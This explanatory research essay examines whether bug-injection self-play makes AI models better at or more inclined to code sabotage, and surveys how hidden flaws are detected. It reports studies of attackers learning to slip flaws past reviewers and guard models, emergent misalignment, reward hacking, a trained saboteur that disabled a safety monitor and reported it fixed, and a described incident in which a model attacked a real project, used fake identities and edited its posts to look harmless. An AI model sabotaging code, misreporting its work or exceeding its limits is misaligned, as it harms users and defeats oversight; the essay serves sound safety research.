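| Opponent | A solver that knows there is a bug | A reviewer that has to decide whether there is one |
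| Where the flaw goes | The injector chooses | The researchers choose |

The attacker therefore practises three of the saboteur's four skills: causing a chosen harm, passing the tests and passing review. It gets no practice at the fourth, finding a good place for a flaw. The attacker is told to make changes that look like routine work, but nobody judges whether a flaw, once found, would pass for an honest mistake.

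Each role had four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, which shared most of their parameters. Over 1,000 rounds of training, the attackers wrote 2,000 patches for a single web application. Pahwa and colleagues then tested the attackers against the starting versions of the reviewers, and the share of attempts that got a working flaw past review rose from 19% to 37%. About 70% of the attackers' patches met all the conditions, both at the start and over the whole run, so the attackers mostly improved at getting past review rather than at writing flaws that worked.

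Attackers and reviewers that trained at the same time improved by similar amounts, so the share of working flaws that got past review stayed near 14% throughout. When the team paired attackers and reviewers from different stages of training, late attackers got about 38% of their working flaws past early reviewers, while early attackers got about 5% past late ones.

So practice at hiding flaws can make a model better at it, at least when the reward depends on success. The implication for bug injection is less clear. An injector whose reward ignores reviewers would probably improve less from the same amount of practice, but it can get much more practice. One training run in *Peer Pressure* took four graphics processors about eight hours, while a standard run of Self-play SWE-RL used 512 processors. Over very long training, even a weak side effect could produce a noticeable improvement.

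Companies also have a reason to train attackers like these, since training against them can make code reviewers more accurate. A reviewer trained against attackers that kept learning scored 64.8% on four unfamiliar applications, while one trained against attackers that never changed scored 60.8%. The score averages the share of harmful patches caught and the share of harmless patches approved, so guessing earns 50%.

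### Attackers facing unfamiliar defenders

An attacker might improve only by learning the habits of the reviewers it trains with. Such improvement would matter less in practice, since a company's reviewers may be people or quite different models. Pahwa and colleagues didn't test their trained code attackers against any reviewer from outside the study. They report the same rise, from 19% to 37%, for attackers trained only against fixed reviewers, after which the rate levelled off. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with one set of reviewers.

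One check comes closer because the reviewer judging the attacker's patches came from a different training run, so neither model had encountered the other in training. The reviewer scored 62.3%, so it made many mistakes. But nobody measured how the same reviewer would have done against an untrained attacker. Both models had also been trained from the same starting model by the same method, so the reviewer was much more like the attacker's training opponent than a human reviewer would be.

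The result is clearer for a task that doesn't involve code. The team used the same method to train attackers to reword harmful requests so that a chatbot will answer them, and guard models to block those requests. They then tested the attackers on WildGuard, a publicly released guard that wasn't used in the training. The attackers' success rate against it rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The final attackers did worse against the guard that had trained alongside them, succeeding only 9.3% of the time. In this task at least, much of what the attackers learned also worked on a guard they hadn't trained against.

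*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found something similar for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved more narrowly, mainly against that defender.

Fooling a chatbot or an agent is a different skill from hiding a flaw in a program, which also has to compile and work. These findings make it more plausible that skill at evading some reviewers would carry over to others. They are weaker evidence about a bug injector, because it has no reviewer to evade.

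### Added skill or general ability

If someone tested a model before and after self-play and found that it had become better at sabotage, there would be two main explanations. Practice at injecting bugs might have taught it a specific skill, or the training might simply have made it a better programmer, which would also make it better at sabotage. The finished model would pose the same risk in either case, but the remedy would differ. If injection practice is responsible, a company could have a separate model inject the bugs and keep the skill out of its products. If general ability is responsible, any training that improves the model's programming will also improve its sabotage, so removing injection would achieve little.

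Several results suggest that the skill comes from general ability. In an early experiment by Pahwa and colleagues, a frontier model tried to hide flaws from a reviewer. Both had fixed parameters but kept notes on what had worked in earlier rounds. The attacker was told to introduce a flaw in 23 rounds, managed it in 20, and got 9 of those 20 past the reviewer. With so few attempts, the true rate of evading review could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds, and there was no clear sign that the notes helped. Still, the model did this without any special training in the experiment. The same team had Claude Opus 4.8 write about 180 distinct flaws for one application, each confirmed by a working exploit, as material for the later training.

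*CyberForge* (2026) describes another agent that adds security flaws to real projects, to create practice material for cybersecurity agents. The agent must retry until the changed project compiles and passes its unit tests, then show that the flaw can do harm. It appears to rely on instructions and examples, not on practice at injection. If a general model can already meet these conditions, it has less to learn about passing tests from injection practice.

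The small model in *Peer Pressure* had much more to learn. Without preparation, only 6% of its patches met the conditions, mostly because the others couldn't be applied to the code or didn't compile. Training on public examples of security flaws raised this to 58%. Much of what it lacked was the ability to write a valid patch, which a strong coding model already has. Even after this training, making the flaw work was harder than passing the tests. About 90% of the patches that compiled passed the tests, but only 72% of those that passed had an exploitable flaw.

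Other results suggest that practice adds something beyond general ability. The further rise from 19% to 37% came after the model could already write valid patches. *GPT-Red* offers a better comparison, because Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker from GPT-5.5 and compared it with an unchanged GPT-5.5 that had the same tools. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two did about equally well at first, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck on the harder tasks while the trained attacker kept making progress. General ability seems to have been enough only for the easier tasks.

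In code sabotage, practice may also matter most when the reviewer is strong or the intended harm is specific. But *GPT-Red* was rewarded for successful attacks, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a major model. Practice at making repairable bugs, with no reviewer, is less likely to help with these harder tasks.

Specialized skill can also transfer poorly to unfamiliar code. The reviewers in *Peer Pressure* scored 87.0% on the application they had trained on, compared with 71.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. On unfamiliar applications, their lead shrank from 15.8 points to 4.4. Pahwa and colleagues didn't make this comparison for attackers, so it is unclear whether a small trained attacker would beat a frontier model at hiding flaws in code that neither had seen.

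Frontier models' results may also reflect more than general ability. Companies don't publish a full list of the tasks they train on, so a recent model that is good at planting bugs may have practised doing so. This is less of a concern for the models in Anthropic's 2024 game, because they came out before the current methods of self-play for software repair. General ability probably accounts for most of what strong models can do in these tests, but the tests can't rule out a contribution from practice.

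### The comparison that would separate them

A before-and-after test can't distinguish the two explanations, because self-play improves injection and general coding together. A better test would compare the starting model with three models that Wei and colleagues have already trained: one on injection alone, one on repair alone and one on both. All four would get the same sabotage tasks and the same reviewer.

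The following invented success rates show what each explanation would predict.

| Model | If injection practice adds a skill | If general ability explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% |
| Repair only | 12% | 18% |
| Injection only | 18% | 8% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

The injection-only model is the most informative because its training made it worse at repair. If it still became better at sabotage, general coding ability would be a poor explanation for the gain. If it became worse at sabotage too, injection practice would look much less worrying. A result in between would suggest that injection practice and general coding ability both play a part.

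Comparing self-play with repair alone is less clear-cut, because self-play also produced better repairs. Researchers could compare checkpoints of the two models that repair bugs equally well. Any remaining difference in sabotage would then be more likely to come from injection. Even so, the repair-only model is an imperfect control, because it sees many injected bugs while fixing them and may learn something about making them.

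The models would also need to try equally hard. A model trained to inject bugs may be more willing to plant a flaw when asked, so researchers should count refusals separately from failed attempts. They could also give the starting model a few examples of the task. If the examples raised its success rate as much as training did, the training would have brought out a skill the model already had.

Liang and colleagues trained an injector and a student from the same starting model, and it would also be useful to compare these two on sabotage tasks. The student never practised injection, so general ability could not easily explain a large advantage for the injector. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the injector had so little practice and the student also learned from a stronger teacher.

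## Whether such training makes a model inclined to sabotage

A model could become better at sabotage without becoming more likely to attempt it. But a model trained to do something bad in one setting sometimes starts misbehaving in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The best-known case came from training models to write flawed code, so training them to inject bugs might have the same effect.

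### An experiment with insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw. The replies contained only code, with no warning about the flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as the team had expected.

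The model unexpectedly gave harmful answers in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. When a user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when another asked for its thoughts about AIs, it said AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With so few questions, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

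The model still refused most openly harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. By contrast, models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but misbehaved less broadly.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1. The published bug injectors are small by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so even if tests found nothing wrong with them, a frontier model might react differently to the same training.

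### When someone asks for the flaw

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code showed similar misbehaviour on the test questions. The researchers hypothesise that the apparent intent matters more than the code. A malicious assistant would give flawed code to someone who wants a working program, but it is ordinary help to give it to a teacher who asked for it.

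Bug injection looks more like the teaching version, because the injector's instructions ask for a bug and say that it will be used to train a repair system, and nobody receives the broken program expecting it to work. If apparent intent is what matters, training on bug injection should have little effect on a model's behaviour elsewhere. Models trained only on repairs, such as SWE-smith's, should change even less, since their training resembles the secure-code control.

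But the comparison is imperfect, because a teacher asking for an example wouldn't need the bug to look accidental or the tests that would reveal it to be weakened, and the injector has to do both. The injector also learns by reinforcement from its own attempts, while GPT-4o imitated a fixed set of 6,000 examples, and a full self-play run may involve far more attempts than that. No published study appears to have tested a trained bug injector with the eight questions, although doing so would take very little work.

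### Misalignment that needs a cue

The reassuring result from the teaching version is now less certain. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined common ways of preventing emergent misalignment and found that models could pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled their training data.

One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. A model trained on 5% insecure code and 95% helpful, harmless conversation behaved well on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers when told to write them as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure-code examples. Another remedy is to train the model on good conversations afterwards, but even after 10,000 of these, a coding-related prompt could still bring out some misalignment. Such prompts brought back the same broad misbehaviour as in the original experiment, which wasn't limited to code.

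The teaching version had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 seemed unaffected by training on openly requested insecure code, but it became significantly misaligned when the test prompts, like the training prompts, said the task was for educational purposes. An honest explanation in the training prompts may therefore confine the problem to similar prompts instead of preventing it.

The implications for self-play depend on which features of the training act as cues. If the cues were a code project and a command line, which are part of nearly every job a coding agent does, the misbehaviour would appear where sabotage matters most. But the injector and the solver work in the same kind of environment and differ only in their instructions, so anything the model learns about breaking programs is more likely to become tied to the injection instructions. That would make ordinary use safer but the problem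 easy to miss, because a tester who had never seen those instructions would be unlikely to write anything like them.

These experiments used small-scale training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, so they show that hidden misalignment of this kind is possible but not that self-play produces it.

### Asking openly for bad behaviour

Some developers use inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training and leaving the request out when people use the model. The request gives an innocent reason for the behaviour, so training tends to have less effect on how the model behaves without it. Bug injection includes a similar request, because the injector has to be told to make bugs.

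The most relevant evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. *Natural emergent misalignment* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. This experiment is closer to self-play than the GPT-4o experiment because the model learned through reinforcement learning.

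Further safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in similar conversations, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Inoculation, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. It reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association.

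Inoculation also has limits. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions when it had no instruction, but 10.4% of its answers were misaligned under the training instruction, and 2.4% under a harmless instruction with similar wording but the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when models learned from examples they had written themselves, or from examples that included reasoning. This is somewhat encouraging for self-play, where the model also learns from its own attempts.

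The same paper suggests that inoculation works less well for behaviour that models already associate strongly with malice. Models may associate planting bugs with malice only moderately, since programmers do it to test software as well as to attack it.

The more serious risk in self-play may come from cheating that nobody asked for. An injector could satisfy the validity checks without making a real bug, or a solver could make the tests pass without repairing the program. Wei and colleagues block some of these tricks, for instance by restoring the test files before they score a repair. If other tricks earned rewards, the model would learn to cheat in ways that the instructions to inject bugs don't cover, much as a model learned to cheat without permission in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

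### Models trained to sabotage their developer

Anthropic has also deliberately trained models to sabotage, to test whether its pre-release checks would catch them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been given knowledge of the company's internal work. They told it to sabotage that work and recorded what it did. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records, and trained new models on the rest. The new models thus learned to sabotage without a visible request, whereas bug-injection training keeps the request for a bug in the prompt.

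Two of the three saboteurs learned from a model told to sabotage subtly, and the third learned from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company act unethically. All three were "overt" saboteurs, meaning their training did not teach them to evade an audit.

The sabotage spread to other Anthropic tasks. Two of the models began giving flawed answers to employees' questions, although their training data included no sessions in which employees asked questions. The sabotage spread much less outside Anthropic's work. The models sometimes sabotaged customers' sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which have the same format as the training data, but the models trained on subtle sabotage did so blatantly in under 1% of cases. The sabotage spread even less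 to coding tasks in a different format.

This spread was narrow partly because the training included examples of normal, helpful work for people outside Anthropic. A model that learns both sabotage and honest work can apparently keep them mostly separate, though the sabotage spreads somewhat to honest work that looks similar. Self-play also mixes breaking programs with repairing them, in almost identical environments.

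To test the audit, Treutlein and colleagues added two harmless models, making five in total. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher who didn't know which models were harmless then had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly. The researcher was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and put the chance that each harmless model was a saboteur below 50%.

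Working alone, the automated agent exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, in some of which the model stated its intention outright. But the agent lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved more than publicly available Claude models. The human found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. In one, a saboteur assigned to repair a crashing safety monitor instead made it stop detecting anything and reported that the service was fixed.

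The audit is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could catch a model that sabotages fairly openly. A model trained to inject subtle bugs would be harder to catch if it became inclined to sabotage, because it would have practised leaving no hint that a bug was deliberate.

### How often ordinary models attempt sabotage

Measuring any effect of bug injection would require comparing it with what models already do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for sabotage in simulations of research at AI companies. The model has to improve, change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself, and could easily do the job badly on purpose.

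*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage by four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated judge flagged some cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Two of the Claude models often refused the work openly, for example when the research would make models less autonomous. Such refusals are inconvenient for the company, but they aren't sabotage because the model isn't hiding anything.

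UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never attempted sabotage unprompted. But if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero attempts in 297 trials is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. With tens of thousands of agents at work, even a much lower rate could produce sabotage every day. All four models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than usual.

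AISI then gave the models the beginning of someone else's sabotage, including the earlier reasoning and actions, and checked whether they continued it. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after seeing earlier reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as more innocent than its own reasoning suggested, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

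This second test would be good to run before and after bug-injection training. An injector often has to finish damage it has already started, and the habit might carry over to sabotage it inherits from another agent. The test also gives rates above zero, so a change would be easier to see.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* study (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) put the company's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that rewarded sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", when a model pursues its goal too hard or gets carried away with a role. When they made the simulations more realistic and removed the nudges to misbehave, the rate fell close to zero.

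To learn whether injection practice raises these rates, a researcher would therefore have to keep the test's realism and incentives exactly the same. Otherwise, changes in the test could easily affect the rates more than the training does.

### The July 2026 incident

Simulations can also miss things. In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way in on the real internet and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. No reviewer did this in the human cases of sabotage described earlier. AISI has found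 no evidence of real-world harm.

The exercise ran 122 times with seven models, and AISI counted 19 actions outside the exercise's intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where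 it had the instructions it needed.

During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it believed this. They replayed the situation in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

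Asking a model what it thinks of sabotage is therefore a poor way to measure its inclination to sabotage. A model trained to inject bugs could give excellent answers about honest programming and still behave differently during a long, difficult task.

### How skill can affect the number of attempts

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. When a model didn't try, they read its reasoning to find out why it stopped.

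| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
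| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real exercise. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment. Their low rates may reflect better behaviour, a better ability to recognise tests, or both.

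Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be out of bounds or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no practical way to carry one out. A more skilful GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. These results suggest that propensity and capability are not independent. If injection practice made a model better at planting flaws, it might also make the model attempt sabotage more often, because more opportunities would look feasible.

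None of this shows that bug injection caused Mythos 5's behaviour, and companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether the model had practised it. Anthropic studied four similar incidents involving its own models and found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 used biased reasoning to justify its attack. Anthropic could not find a single cause for this reasoning, though it became less common when the company added more alignment training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours finishing the task too strongly, but they have only indirect evidence. If they are right, rewarding a model for repairing bugs could encourage such recklessness as much as rewarding it for injecting them.

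## How well hidden flaws are detected

Researchers can check whether a model sabotages code by studying the model, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their overt saboteurs, or by inspecting the code it writes. Inspection doesn't depend on the model revealing its intentions, but the inspector needs something to compare the code with, such as a list of known mistakes, an earlier version or a written specification. The inspector will miss a flaw that doesn't conflict with anything used for comparison.

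### Static analysis

A static analyser examines a program without running it and reports code that matches known kinds of mistake, such as using a value that might be missing. It covers every line, including lines that no test runs, and some analysers can prove that a particular kind of mistake is absent. But "more than 50" is valid code, so an analyser has no basis for reporting the bookshop bug unless someone has written the shop's delivery promise in a form the tool can check.

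Static analysers also raise false alarms, and someone has to separate these from the real problems. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, included a small test of this. In the August 2025 final, AI systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching real open-source projects for planted flaws and trying to repair them. The systems also received 13 alerts, 8 of them genuine, in the format that static analysers use.

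*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the competition, reports that one system judged 10 of the 13 alerts correctly and another judged 9 correctly. Calling every alert genuine would have been correct for 8. Two systems that relied mainly on finding an input that triggered the flaw made no mistakes, but one judged only seven alerts and the other only one. The organizers chose the alerts, so the test doesn't show how many flaws static analysis would have found by itself.

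### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Engineers usually add checks that stop the program when it misuses memory, so that errors that might otherwise go unnoticed also count as crashes. An input that causes a crash is proof of a real fault, but fuzzing can miss flaws that don't cause a crash or that are in code the inputs didn't reach.

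Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws in the competition's scored tasks, three times for up to six hours each. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often needed inputs in complicated formats, which random changes rarely produce. The C result overstates how well fuzzing finds hidden flaws, because the organizers made many of the C flaws easy to find in order to test the repairs.

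The teams' systems, most of which combined fuzzing with language models, found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the language models, which could read the code and construct an input that met its conditions. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws in total and patched 43. The 54 found are 86% of the 63 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues count, or 77% of the 70 counted in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

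These results are good, but the competition suited the method. A system got credit for finding a flaw only if it supplied an input that made the program fail in a recognizable way, such as by crashing. The flaws were also unlike those a saboteur would choose, because the organizers modelled most of them on past vulnerabilities, and a few were backdoors identified by a label in the code.

A fuzzer could send the bookshop program a million orders, including several of exactly 50 euros, and report nothing, because wrongly charging for delivery doesn't crash the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for faults like this, where software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs,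 and the simplest methods worked best.

Fuzzing is more useful when the rule is stated. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system that writes down rules the program should obey, then has a fuzzer search for inputs that break them. On two collections of bugs, the system found 34–370% more bugs than leading AI agents, including the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. This approach could catch the bookshop bug if the delivery promise is among the rules. A saboteur would do better with a flaw that breaks a rule that hasn't been written down.

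### Comparison with an earlier version

Searching a change for flaws is easier than searching a whole program. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 30 of the 63 planted flaws were in tasks that gave the system a recent change to examine, typically a few hundred lines within a much larger project. These tasks contained 15 of the 22 flaws that the teams found and the fuzzer missed, so knowing where to look probably helped.

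Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. If the old bookshop program gave free delivery at 50 euros and the new one doesn't, the comparison shows the change even if nobody remembers the rule, but it doesn't show which version is right. If the patch was meant to change delivery charges, the faulty result will be one of many differences, most of them intended. If the flaw is in a new feature, there is no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

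Comparing two copies of the code works best when they should be identical, as in the nightly checks that exposed the 2003 Linux backdoor. Comparing the packaged release of XZ Utils with its public codebase would also have shown the step that activated the backdoor, although such packages often contain extra files for legitimate reasons.

### Human review

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) describes the first large study of whether developers notice sabotage by an AI agent they are working with. More than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a realistic programming job, assisted by GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a hidden malicious task, and 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. Their feedback suggested they had reviewed little of the code, found the agent's cover story plausible and trusted the agent too much.

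The hidden task was to steal data, not to plant a subtle bug. Code that steals data is arguably easier to recognize, because its purpose is fairly clear to anyone who reads it. The result is therefore better evidence of how little people read the code than of how well they spot flaws in code they do read. A subtle bug would probably have escaped detection at least as often.

In one version of the experiment, a safety monitor warned the developers about the malicious code. Fewer sabotage attempts succeeded, but 56% of the developers still accepted the code. A more accurate monitor wouldn't have helped them, since this one had already flagged the code.

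Careful reading doesn't reliably find hidden bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to review short programs with planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

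In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over routine review and that people should approve only high-risk or unusual changes. Monperrus contends that people reviewing an agent's code approve it because it looks right and passes the tests, which gives a false sense of security. The 94% failure rate supports that claim, but it doesn't show that agents would be better at catching sabotage. Monperrus presents no new data and acknowledges that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots. To address this, Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change.

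### Review by language models

Auditing Sabotage Bench, published in April 2026, tests how well auditors find sabotage in machine-learning research code, where a sabotaged program can run normally and still lead to the wrong conclusion. It contains nine research codebases, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions that change a key finding. An auditor receives the research paper and one version of the code, which has an even chance of being sabotaged. The auditor estimates the probability of sabotage and proposes five repairs, with the most promising first.

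The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unsabotaged one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect auditor scores 1.

| Auditor | Who made the sabotage | AUROC | First repair correct | One of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A person | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | A person | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
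| Best model on each measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

The 31 human auditors each had two hours and a report from GPT-5.2, and they said they relied heavily on models to understand the code. Their results therefore do not measure unaided human skill, which might well be lower.

The auditors caught logic errors more often than poor design choices. Gemini's five suggestions nearly always included the correct fix when the flaw was a mistake in the code or the mathematics. Auditors often missed unsuitable choices of data or settings, and for four such flaws every auditor's success rate was below 20%. A logic error is usually wrong whatever the program is for, but an auditor has to understand the experiment to judge a design choice, which may be sensible in one experiment and ruin another. Poor design choices are also easier to pass off as honest mistakes. Omissions, where nothing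 in the material mentions a choice that matters, were the hardest flaws to detect.

Claude's sabotage was about as hard to recognize as the human-made sabotage but easier to repair. The person was the better saboteur by that measure, although a single person made all the human examples. Both could try several ideas and keep one that worked, which helped considerably because most of the person's ideas failed at first. The hard part was predicting which change would reverse a finding, because the results of machine-learning experiments often survive small changes. An injector in self-play also has to predict the effects of a change, but it can check its predictions by running a test suite, which is usually much quicker than repeating an experiment.

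Honest research code also contains bugs and odd decisions, which led to many false alarms. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors generally overestimated the probability of sabotage, while Claude Opus 4.6 underestimated it, often giving a low probability even when it had proposed the correct fix.

False alarms matter much more in ordinary work than in a test where half the codebases are sabotaged. Suppose one change in 1,000 is sabotaged, and a reviewer flags 70% of sabotaged changes and 30% of honest ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.77 allows. Out of 100,000 changes, the reviewer flags 70 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 29,970 honest ones, so only about one flag in 430 is correct. The reviewer could require stronger evidence before flagging a change, but would then miss more sabotage.

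These figures are a rough guide. The benchmark is small, and the models may have remembered some of the published research it uses, which would inflate their scores. But the figures date from early 2026 or before, and models became noticeably better at catching logical errors even while the researchers were building the test. There is less sign of progress in catching flawed design choices.

### Formal proof

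A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program meets a specification. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, while tests try only some. Such proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone wrote them for ordinary software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, each of which feeds generated inputs into a library through a chosen entry point. The project converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that the compiled programs met them.

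The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, they guarantee that on any input under 64 MB the compiled test program exits normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing an assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors. It also assumes that the real processor and the Linux operating system behave like the mathematical models used in the proofs.

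Within those limits, a proof is far stronger than fuzzing. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A saboteur who relied on a rare memory error would have to put it somewhere the proofs don't cover.

But the bookshop program could pass, because it exits normally after charging the customer for delivery, and the proofs don't show that a library's answers are right. They also don't cover code that the fuzz tests never call, or the same library compiled for other processors. The processor limit may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the family of processors in most servers.

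A more demanding specification can rule out wrong answers too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to the published standard for its data format. A flaw that made it depart from the standard would have prevented the proof. Most software has no such standard. The bookshop has only a sentence on its website, and someone would have to turn that into a precise rule without making the same mistake as the programmer.

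Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its own specification and model of the program. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work is deciding what to prove. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of a blockchain called Monad, found a fault through a proof about its code that ordinary review by Claude had missed. It has also seen that a proof about a design can miss faults where the program departs from that design.

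A proof also depends on software that it doesn't cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. In 105 million runs, the verified code itself had none of the memory errors the researcher was checking for, according to a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes from the post. Both bugs that turned up were outside what the proofs covered.

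A program can be proved to meet its specification and still contain sabotage if the specification permits the harm, or if the flaw is in something the proof doesn't cover. This matters especially when one model writes the program, the specification and the proof. A computer can check the proof, but a person or an independent model still has to check the specification. This is usually less work than reviewing the whole program, which helps when careful reviewers are scarce.

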